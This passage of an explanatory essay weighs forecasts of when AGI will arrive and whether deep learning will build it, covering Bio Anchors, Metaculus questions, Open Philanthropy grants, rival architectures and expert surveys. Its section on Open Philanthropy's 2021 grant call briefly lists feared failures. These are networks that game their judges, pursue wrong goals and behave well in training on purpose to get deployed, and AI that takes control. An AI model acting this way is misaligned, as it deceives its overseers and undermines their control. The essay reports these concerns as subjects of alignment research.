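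The argument fails if present methods would not work however much was spent on them, and Yudkowsky suspected this was true of the GPT design. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design had a good chance of working, especially with decades of improvements. Neither had much evidence about systems thousands of times larger than GPT-3. In his essay, Yudkowsky also partly conceded a related point, that he could not call the 2050 estimate uninformative and also use it as evidence that AGI would come sooner. He found the brain comparisons almost uninformative and expected an earlier date for other reasons.

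Karnofsky's reply supports 2050 as a latest date, but not the assumption about deep learning. If a cheaper successor produces transformative AI in 2040, the date will have been correct, but researchers who spent the years before that on neural networks may have studied the wrong kind of system. A latest date is a good reason to start alignment research soon, but researchers choosing what to work on also need a forecast of which method will produce transformative AI.

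Karnofsky argued briefly that a completely different paradigm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, was possible, but he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. He also suggested that AI may have changed paradigms more often before 2012 because its methods were producing less progress. This second point is a sensible reason to doubt that the old rate of change will continue. The lack of a visible successor is weaker evidence that deep learning will last, for the reason Jensen and colleagues gave.

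### How the forecast has fared

By 2026 few people who followed the subject still expected AGI as late as the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) attributed most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had based it mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For transformative AI she assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as many had on the image recognition benchmark. She said she had done "very little research" into this part of the model.

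Algorithms for the most advanced models have in fact become about three times as efficient each year. Putting that rate into the worked path, and changing nothing else, moves the date from 2049 to 2035. Growth in computing power was also somewhat faster than Cotra expected. Alexander puts the combined improvement at 10.7 times a year, and at that rate the path ends in 2031. He compares this with an expected 3.6 times a year, which would give 2041. (The 2.5 in the worked path uses Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, when she thought growth would slow.)

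The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two growth rates determined the answer, but wrong to single out cheaper computing, which was not where the forecast failed.

Alexander finds no paradigm shift since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky described. The reasoning models of 2024, which write out long chains of working before they answer, come closest, but he considers them too small a change to count. Cotra's assumption about the method has therefore held for six years, though the date she forecast now looks much too late.

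Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Language models have improved far beyond GPT-4, but their developers did more than enlarge the original GPT design. They also trained the models by reward on problems with checkable answers and gave them more time to reason. His claim about the original design may well be true, but the additions that overcame its limits were still deep learning by his own classification.

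Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because somebody found a better method first. Alexander credits him with being right about the date and thinks the first possibility is happening. But only the second involves replacing deep learning, so an early AGI built from neural networks would not confirm that a new paradigm was on its way.

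The shorter forecast also weakens Yudkowsky's objection. He was right that a mid-century forecast could not safely assume the methods of 2020, but a forecast for the next five years can assume today's methods with much more confidence. A path that ends in 2049 requires deep learning to keep its lead for another 23 years, and Gott's formula gives this a 38% chance. The chance rises to 74% for a path that ends in 2031.

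### A forecast of the method

Cotra and Yudkowsky argued mainly about dates, while Barnett's Metaculus question was about the method. The median answer was 95% and the mean was 84.8%.

The gap arises because the median doesn't depend on how low the lowest answers are. At least half the forecasters answered between 95% and 100%, so the other half must have averaged about 70% to 75% for the mean to be 84.8%. That lower half could include a small group of strong sceptics. For example, if 85% of forecasters answered exactly 95%, the remaining 15% would have averaged only 27%.

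The choice between the median and the mean matters for planning research, because the median leaves a 5% chance of some other method and the mean leaves 15%. The median is safer if the low answers came from people who were careless or had a different definition in mind, but the mean makes more sense if those people had serious reasons for doubt. Metaculus forecasters also have little incentive to answer carefully when a question may not be settled for many years.

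The answer depends heavily on when one expects AGI. A forecaster might give AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and be 98% sure that it would then be based on deep learning. If the forecaster is only 60% sure that a later AGI would be, the overall probability is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%. To reach 95%, the forecaster would have to be 88% sure even for a later AGI. A high forecast on Metaculus can therefore reflect confidence that AGI is near as much as confidence that deep learning will last.

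Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a figure that looks much less favourable to deep learning. They put the chance that anyone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043 at 60%, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to do it. This was the first of ten steps that all had to happen:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
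| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Run it for less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expand production of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Avoid delay by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid delay by war | 70% |
| Avoid delay by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid delay by economic depression | 95% |

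The product is 0.4%. The essay was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

The 60% and the Metaculus 95% are compatible. Metaculus asked which method would produce the first AGI, whenever it arrived, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether any good enough method would exist by 2043. Someone who accepts both figures could multiply them to get a 57% chance of having suitable deep learning algorithms by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not assume any particular algorithm, so they gave no figure for deep learning's chances against other methods.

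Cotra gave 90% of the weight to hypotheses in which the methods of 2020 would be enough, given sufficient computation, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that fundamental improvements were still missing. They gave their first two steps, which concern algorithms and learning, a combined chance of only 24%. Yet raising the first step to 100% would lift their overall estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The largest single obstacle was the cost of running the system, partly because they estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 10,000 times the figure that Yudkowsky attributed to Cotra's model. Their target was also much harder to reach than Cotra's, because it included physical work at prices no higher than human wages.

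Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small answer. They tried to correct for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but the result is still very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. For instance, raising each of the seven estimates of 70% or lower by a fifth of its value would make the product about 3.6 times as large.

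### Grants for work on neural networks

In 2022, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably provided most of the funding for AI safety. Its assumptions could therefore affect what much of the field worked on.

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, offering each project up to $1 million for up to two years. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the background section, thought it plausible that AI would do most productive labour more cheaply than people later this century. They worried that such systems might acquire goals nobody wanted and use them to take control, and that competition might push companies or armies to deploy them anyway.

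These are reasons to work on alignment. The call gives no reason for choosing deep learning, and says only that it focuses on scenarios in which people build advanced AI "out of large neural networks". An earlier draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, cites Cotra's report in a footnote to support the claim about labour. The footnote shows that her forecast influenced the case for urgency. Her assumption that advanced AI would be built with deep learning may also have influenced the call, though most AI researchers were using neural networks by 2021 and a funder would hardly have needed her report to focus on them.

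The call's list of possible failures depends more visibly on deep learning. All of them concern a network that people train by rewarding behaviour they approve of:

- The behaviour may be too complicated for people to judge.
- The network may learn to do things that only look good to its judges.
- It may behave well in training, then skilfully pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.
- It may behave well during training on purpose, so that people deploy it.

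Open Philanthropy asked for work on measuring such risks, improving human feedback, understanding how networks work internally, and making AI systems truthful. It suggested that applicants use existing language models such as GPT-2 and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger ones.

The grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives the total as $14.5 million, while the version published by Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, gives $16.6 million. Several recipients were university researchers who studied the inner workings of neural networks, including David Bau at Northeastern and Roger Grosse at Toronto. In a later call, with applications due in April 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 research areas. It named one of the call's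 five broad categories after the misbehaviour of LLMs, so part of the programme now depended on one kind of deep learning system remaining important.

A funder can bet on deep learning without being sure that it will last. In 2022 Karnofsky described "nearcasting", which means asking how people should handle transformative AI if it arrives in a world much like today's. In his main example, a leading company believes it could build transformative AI within a year by training a neural network on human feedback across many kinds of task. He asks what the company should do to keep the system safe, using only techniques that already exist or are close at hand.

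Nearcasting avoids much of the uncertainty about methods. In 2022 deep learning had led the field for ten years, so Gott's formula gave it an 83% chance of leading for another two, but only a 33% chance of leading for another twenty. The assumption that deep learning will still lead is therefore safest if transformative AI arrives soon, which is also when there is least time to prepare. If it takes longer, planners can repeat the exercise every year or two with the methods then in use. Christiano's argument from timing in 2016 was similar, except that he also expected the work to carry over if AGI came late.

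A company can easily repeat the exercise and revise its emergency plan, but a researcher would find it harder to change specialty. A two-year grant can end when the methods change, but a doctoral student may need five years to become an expert on how neural networks work internally, and a university may employ that expert for another thirty. Investments that take longer to produce results depend more on a forecast that deep learning will last, which nearcasting, by design, does not provide.

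## Rival methods, 2022 to 2026

By October 2022, two professors, Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, had made a public bet on how long the transformer would last. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model" would still "hold the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Rush bet that a different design would have taken over by then.

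The bet concerns one neural network design, so neither outcome would end deep learning. Most of the rival methods that people have promoted since 2022 wouldn't end it either, though a few would do away with gradient descent.

### The bet on transformers

Rush told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he made the bet partly because S4, a new kind of network called a state-space model, was doing well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. He hoped that someone with a small budget would come up with something radically new, but he already expected to lose. Training a very large model requires planning years ahead, which discourages risky changes. If manufacturers then build chips around transformers, rival designs become even harder to try.

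Frankle noted that convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text had both stayed in use for decades, and he thought fundamental improvements in design were hard to find. In May 2023 he told the podcast Latent Space that he couldn't wait to collect from Rush. A colleague pointed out that the result might depend on what counts as attention, the mechanism that defines a transformer.

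That problem has grown since. According to a trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that copies the bet, Rush accepts a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. A related market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer*, classifies a model by the mechanism that does most of the passing of information between tokens. A model that relies on attention counts as a transformer, even if it uses a variant called linear attention that needs less computation, but a state-space model doesn't. The researcher Michael Poli told Lambert (2023), in *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI*, that linear attention and state-space models share nearly the same basic mathematics. Two very similar models could therefore be classified differently.

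Even so, Frankle looks very likely to win. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (October 2026) still described attention as the mechanism behind the current AI revolution. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) is almost the same question as the bet, and its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% in October 2025, up from 90% among 16 forecasters in February. Manifold's estimate was only 64% in April 2026, perhaps because traders worried about how the judges would treat a borderline model. The leading companies also publish little about how their models are designed, so Frankle and Rush may have to settle the bet partly on trust.

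A win for Frankle would show that laboratories kept using the transformer, but not that nothing better was available. Rush himself said the bet was about the sociology of science as well as its progress. Some laboratories are looking for a replacement. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, as Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reported.

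### Why attention gets expensive

Attention lets a network use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The network turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "Anna lost her keys", for example, it can give "Anna" a large weight when it processes "her".

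If each token is compared with itself and everything before it, a text of *n* tokens needs this many comparisons in each attention layer:

comparisons = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

A transformer's attention compares each token with itself and every token before it. That takes 500,500 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. Attention is only part of a transformer's computation, so this hardly matters for a short question, but it matters a great deal for a long report or a large body of code.

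Memory is also a problem, because the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. For a model with 70 billion parameters reading a million tokens, the cache takes up about 320 gigabytes, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

Recurrent networks avoid both costs. They were the usual choice for translation until the inventors of the transformer replaced their recurrent layers with attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A recurrent network summarises everything it has read in a state of fixed size, and updates the state at each token. A state-space model is a close relative with an especially simple update. With a state of just one number, it would be:

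new state = *a* × old state + *b* × input

Each token requires one update, so doubling the text only doubles the work, and the state never grows. The drawback is that the model gradually forgets earlier tokens. If *a* is 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten more tokens, and to less than 0.003% after a hundred. Real models use many such numbers, including some that make contributions fade slowly.

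Older recurrent networks had to process tokens in order during training, so they couldn't make full use of graphics chips, which can do many calculations at once. S4 avoids this because *a* and *b* are the same at every step. The whole sequence of updates then becomes one large weighted sum, which the chip can compute in parallel.

But with fixed values of *a* and *b*, the model applies the same update to a crucial name as to a stray comma. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, makes the update depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. S4's shortcut doesn't work when the update varies by token, so Dao instead kept the state in a small, fast memory next to the chip's processors. This memory holds only about 20 megabytes on Nvidia's A100 chip, but it moves data more than ten times as fast as the main memory.

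Gu and Dao trained versions of Mamba with up to about 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. These models did as well as, or slightly better than, transformers trained on the same amount of text. Dao told Lambert that this was more of a proof of concept, since models of that size were too weak to be very useful.

### Hybrids, and cheaper attention

A fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long document. Dao compares relying on one to answering questions about a document from memory, whereas a transformer can look back at the text. In 2023, Poli's team combined both approaches in a hybrid called StripedHyena, and found repeatedly that a mixture of layer types worked better than any one type alone.

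If only one layer in four uses full attention, the cache shrinks to about a quarter, so Dubach's 320 gigabytes would become 80, plus a little for the fixed-size states. The comparisons also fall to a quarter, but they still grow with the square of the text's length. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a hybrid with this ratio, and reported that it cut the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. In the same month another Chinese company, MiniMax, went back to full attention for its M2 model after using a hybrid in an earlier one, because it found that the layers without full attention hurt performance on complex reasoning.

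*The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods alongside efforts to make attention itself more efficient. Those efforts have made it harder for the rivals to compete. In 2022 Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which does the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory. Dao said in Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2* that it ran two to four times as fast. Many earlier shortcuts had skipped some of the comparisons, and he was surprised to learn that they often saved no time in practice, because chips spent most of their time reading and writing memory.

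Sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of the others, has since become more practical. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in which a small component that needs little compute selects the tokens that receive full attention. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that this saved enough for DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices. Subquadratic, a Miami company, says the compute needed for DeepSeek's selection step still grows with the square of the text's length, and claims to have a method that avoids this. An outside evaluation found that Subquadratic's model retrieved information almost perfectly from texts of 12 million tokens. But nobody has verified the company's central claim, and it has admitted that it didn't train its model from scratch.

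None of this threatens deep learning. Developers train all these models by gradient descent, and the designs are similar enough that parts of one can be used in another. In 2024 the makers of RWKV, a recurrent language model, put linear attention layers into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series (Latent Space, 2024). Jensen and colleagues likewise list state-space models among possible improvements to deep networks rather than among candidates for a new paradigm.

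### Text diffusion

Most LLMs write one token at a time, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs of the network. A diffusion model fills in many tokens at once. During training, the developers hide a random share of the tokens in a passage and adjust the network by gradient descent until it restores them well. To write an answer, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in a few at each step, usually the ones it is most confident about. If it fills in ten per step, the same 200-token answer takes only 20 runs.

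The drawback is that the model chooses the tokens within a step independently of one another. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that fills in both words in the same step might write "New Angeles". Filling in fewer tokens per step makes such errors rarer but loses some of the speed.

In February 2025, Chinese researchers released LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion followed in May. By Google's figures, it roughly matched one of the company's small conventional models at coding and wrote much faster, but did considerably worse on hard science questions.

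Diffusion changes how a model produces text but doesn't require a particular kind of network, and the network is often a transformer. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count for the bet, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

### Predicting the world, and learning from it

Yann LeCun, who doubts that LLMs can reach human-level intelligence, has worked since 2022 on a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns mainly from video, by predicting a representation of the next few seconds rather than every pixel. The representation can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. A system that tried to predict every pixel would waste most of its effort on them.

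One network encodes the visible part of a video, and another encodes the hidden part. A third, the predictor, uses the first encoding to predict the second, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the actual encoding. The networks could easily reach zero loss without learning anything useful by encoding every video as the same list of numbers. Developers commonly prevent this by applying gradient descent only to the first encoder and the predictor, while the second encoder's weights slowly follow the first's.

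In June 2025 Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to predict the effects of the robot's movements. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of possible movements and chose the one whose result came closest. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and move objects, though it had no training data from either place. The tasks were simple, and the result is only weak evidence on whether JEPA can match LLMs at general reasoning. V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer trained by gradient descent, so its success would favor deep learning, and arguably Frankle.

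Sutton wants an agent that, unlike a current LLM, keeps adjusting its weights for as long as it runs, using the results of its own actions. In 2025 he presented a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill with its own stopping point, such as walking to a door. An OaK agent sets itself small goals, learns an option for reaching each one, learns to predict where each option leads, and plans with those predictions.

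Ordinary deep learning works poorly when training never ends. In experiments that Sutton and his colleagues published in 2024, networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps gradient descent but regularly resets a few little-used parts of the network to random values. An agent built this way would still be a deep learning system, though it would keep training while in use. OaK was a design and not a working system when Sutton presented it, so whether it counts as deep learning depends on how someone builds it.

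### Networks that propose and programs that check

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules. In the version with the best results so far, the network proposes answers and a symbolic program checks them. In mathematics, for example, the network can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows logically.

A strict checker makes an unreliable network much more useful by rejecting its wrong answers. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 is right is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. In practice, attempts by the same network tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure is lower. The method also works only where someone can state precisely what a correct answer is, which is possible for a theorem but not for good advice.

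Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with a formal proof checker. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a Google DeepMind model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English reached gold-medal standard without a formal checker. At that level, at least, a better network mattered more than the symbolic part, which supports classifying hybrids like AlphaProof as deep learning.

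Integrating the two parts more closely is harder. Jensen and colleagues explain that a network stores information across many weights, while symbolic programs need distinct symbols to manipulate, and that translating between the two is complex. Researchers have found no general way to do it. Some are building systems in which even the symbolic part is differentiable, so that gradient descent can train the whole system. If that works, the symbolic part will have become part of deep learning.

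Program synthesis searches for a program that does a given job. For one of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, that would be a short program that applies the hidden rule. The number of candidates grows very quickly with program length. With 50 possible operations, there are 50^8, or about 39 trillion, programs that are eight operations long. If a network can narrow each choice to the three most likely operations, only 6,561 remain.

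AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, uses LLMs to suggest changes to a program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969. Gradient descent trained the LLMs but not the program they found, which makes program synthesis harder to classify than the other hybrids. If an LLM one day wrote a highly capable AI that contained no neural network, deep learning would have produced the method that replaced it.

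### Brain-like hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate the physical structure of nerve tissue. They keep memory and computation close together, which saves time and energy. Their artificial neurons usually communicate in spikes. Each neuron accumulates charge from its inputs and fires once the charge passes a threshold. Jensen and colleagues think these chips are best suited to small devices where size, weight and power matter most. They also list serious drawbacks, including results that vary from one run or machine to the next.

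A neuron in a spiking network either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Backpropagation can't handle these jumps directly, so many researchers replace them with a smooth curve when they calculate slopes, and then train the network by gradient descent as usual. A neuromorphic chip running a network trained this way would be new hardware for deep learning.

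Local learning rules are a real alternative to backpropagation. They change each weight according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, without a signal sent back from the output. In one common rule, the connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger if A fires just before B, and weaker if A fires just after. This suits the hardware, because no part of the chip has to wait for a correction from elsewhere. But the changes don't depend on whether the system's final answer was right. Backpropagation solves this problem, and local rules have so far worked mainly on much smaller tasks than those LLMs perform.

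In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Despite its size, it has nothing like the general abilities of an LLM.

### Which rivals would end deep learning

The table uses the strict definition of deep learning and classifies hybrids by the part that would be hardest to replace.

| Method | What it changes | Gradient descent? | Effect if it came to lead the field |
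|---|---|---|---|
| State-space models and hybrids | How the network remembers earlier text | Yes | Changes deep learning |
| Text diffusion | The order in which the model writes | Yes | Changes deep learning |
| JEPA | What the network predicts | Yes | Changes deep learning |
| Sutton's continual learners | When learning happens | Probably | Changes deep learning, unless a new learning rule replaces gradient descent |
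| Neuro-symbolic proposing and checking | What happens to the network's answers | Yes, for the network | Changes deep learning |
| Program synthesis guided by a network | The form of the finished product | Yes, for the guide | Changes deep learning, or ends it if the programs it finds become the leading AI systems |
| Program synthesis without a network | The whole method | No | Ends deep learning |
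| Neuromorphic chips with gradient training | The hardware | Yes | Changes deep learning |
| Neuromorphic chips with local learning rules | The hardware and the learning rule | No | Ends deep learning |

The methods with the most impressive recent results would all leave deep learning in place. This is partly because of the lock-in that Klinger and colleagues described, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the other methods are worse ideas.

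### The Computing Community Consortium's six directions

The most systematic attempt to list possible successors is the July 2025 paper by Jensen and colleagues for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research in the United States. They gathered ideas at round tables with AI researchers in February and March 2025, and chose six directions:

- **Neuro-symbolic AI** combines neural networks with logic and existing knowledge.
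- **Neuromorphic AI** runs on hardware modelled on nerve tissue.
- **Embodied AI** learns by acting through a body, or in a realistic simulation.
- **Multi-agent AI** divides work among specialists, such as a planner, a coder and a critic, that can check one another.
- **Human-centred AI** works with people instead of replacing them, and so needs to understand social situations.
- **Quantum AI** uses quantum computers for problems such as search and optimisation.

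Each direction had to meet four criteria. It had to be distinct enough that some research would clearly fall outside it, and "possible, but not necessarily likely". It also had to include both a goal and a means of reaching it, and respond to a specific technical issue, such as a weakness of current systems. Jensen and colleagues state that they are not trying to predict the future. They add that the directions overlap, that the list is incomplete, and that the next paradigm may be one nobody has foreseen.

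The paper uses "paradigm" too broadly for a forecast about deep learning. Embodied, multi-agent and human-centred AI are defined by what a system does or how its parts are organised, and any of them could use a neural network trained by gradient descent. The paper's references for multi-agent AI include a research system that Anthropic built from its language models. Quantum computers might eventually offer another way to search for good weights, but according to the paper, current machines cannot directly handle problems with thousands of variables, and an LLM has billions of weights. Neuromorphic AI is therefore the direction most likely to displace deep learning, but only if it comes with a new learning rule.

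Jensen and colleagues nevertheless consider an eventual paradigm shift "virtually inevitable", though they give no date. They also argue for more government funding of research into alternatives, so they have some reason to stress that deep learning won't last. But their argument for the funding doesn't depend on a forecast. Governments supported neural networks as one of several approaches for decades before anyone could tell that they would succeed, and Jensen and colleagues want governments to fund a range of approaches again.

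## What experts predict in 2025 and 2026, and what could keep or end deep learning's lead

Jensen and colleagues asked what might come after today's methods. Most AI researchers instead argue about whether those methods are enough to reach AGI.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The association had asked 24 researchers to write about 17 themes, and 475 people answered a survey on the same themes. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

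The best-known result is that 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* applied this figure to all 475 researchers, but respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems with a body. If the AGI questions drew a share in the same range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. Even with 150 people, the margin of error would be only about seven percentage points. Self-selection is the bigger problem, since people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose the theme.

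The wording also allows a narrower reading than most press accounts gave it. Scaling up usually means adding computing power, data and parameters, so a researcher could be certain that AGI will be a neural network and still call scaling unlikely to succeed, because they expect the network to need a new kind of memory. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* instead reported that hundreds of researchers think the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way, and AAAI itself took the answers as a sign of doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient". The panel also worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so respondents may have disagreed about whether those models counted as a "current approach".

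The survey's finding on symbolic methods is less favorable to deep learning. Among respondents who chose the reasoning theme, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, including 24.8% who said at least 75%. Everyone else said 25% or less, so the answer options were probably 25 points apart, which would mean about 37% chose exactly 50%.

Half is also a natural answer for somebody who isn't sure what the percentage measures. It could measure lines of code, computation or decisions, and the results would be very different. In AlphaProof, for example, a symbolic checker might do little of the computation but still decide whether each proof is valid. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* called the result a strong consensus, which seems too strong for 62% on a question this vague. Only 23.7% of the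 same respondents thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

### Doubting scaling while betting on deep learning

The 76% seems to conflict with the median forecast of 95% on Metaculus that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. The two are easy to reconcile. Suppose a respondent gives scaling alone a 15% chance of producing AGI, and so ticks "unlikely". Any AGI that comes from scaling alone will be a deep learning system. If AGI needs something more, the respondent is 90% sure that it will be an addition to neural networks trained by gradient descent. The overall chance that AGI is based on deep learning is then:

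0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 90% = 91.5%

To reach 95%, the respondent would have to be 94% sure that the missing ideas will add to neural networks rather than replace them. A respondent who gave scaling only a 5% chance would have to be 95% sure, so the opinion about scaling makes almost no difference to the estimate. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the missing ideas are additions or replacements, which the question about scaling did not cover.

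The question about symbolic AI came closer. Someone who expects a half-symbolic AGI could still call it a deep learning system if the network were the hardest part to replace. That label would be hard to defend for a system that used a network to interpret camera images and hand-built logic to plan. A researcher might put the chance that AGI will be half-symbolic at 60%, and expect half of such systems to count as deep learning. Even if every other kind of AGI counted, the overall chance that AGI will be a deep learning system would be 70%, well below the Metaculus figure. If 62% of AI researchers hold a view like this, they disagree with the forecasters, but they may have been thinking of something like AlphaProof, which would be compatible with the forecast.

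Expert opinion has changed a lot since Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, in which only about four in ten respondents expected neural networks to be among the main contributors to human-level AI.

### What the critics expect to go

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In January he told the *Financial Times* that LLMs are a dead end for superintelligence because language constrains them (Storyboard18, *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about*, 2026). He made the same case at the RAISE summit in July (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He has also said that LLMs are becoming really good at writing code, but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision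 challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

Later successes haven't changed LeCun's mind. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere, despite billions of hours of training data. One reader objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun would presumably agree, since he thinks people spend those years learning how the world works and that LLMs never learn this.

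He has also tried to put numbers on this. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, published on 30 November, gives the calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

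16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what they saw the second before, while a page of text contains much less repetition. People who are blind from birth also become fully intelligent without any of the 115 terabytes. The conclusion may still be true, but it applies only to models trained on text alone. Many leading models now train on images too, and the argument doesn't count against neural networks or gradient descent, which LeCun's own designs use. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* notes that AMI presents its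 models as a complement to LLMs, a softer position than LeCun's earlier one.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is mainly dissatisfied with how models are trained. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was now returning. He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. He thought current models' main fault was that they generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He did not disclose how he hopes to build it, but the ideas he discussed were ways to train neural networks better.

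On the same podcast that September, Sutton argued that LLMs imitate people without having goals of their own, so outcomes give them no measure of whether they acted well. He wants systems that keep learning while in use, which would probably still use a modified form of gradient descent.

Marcus still wants a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander contrasts the two best-known critics: LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from within deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

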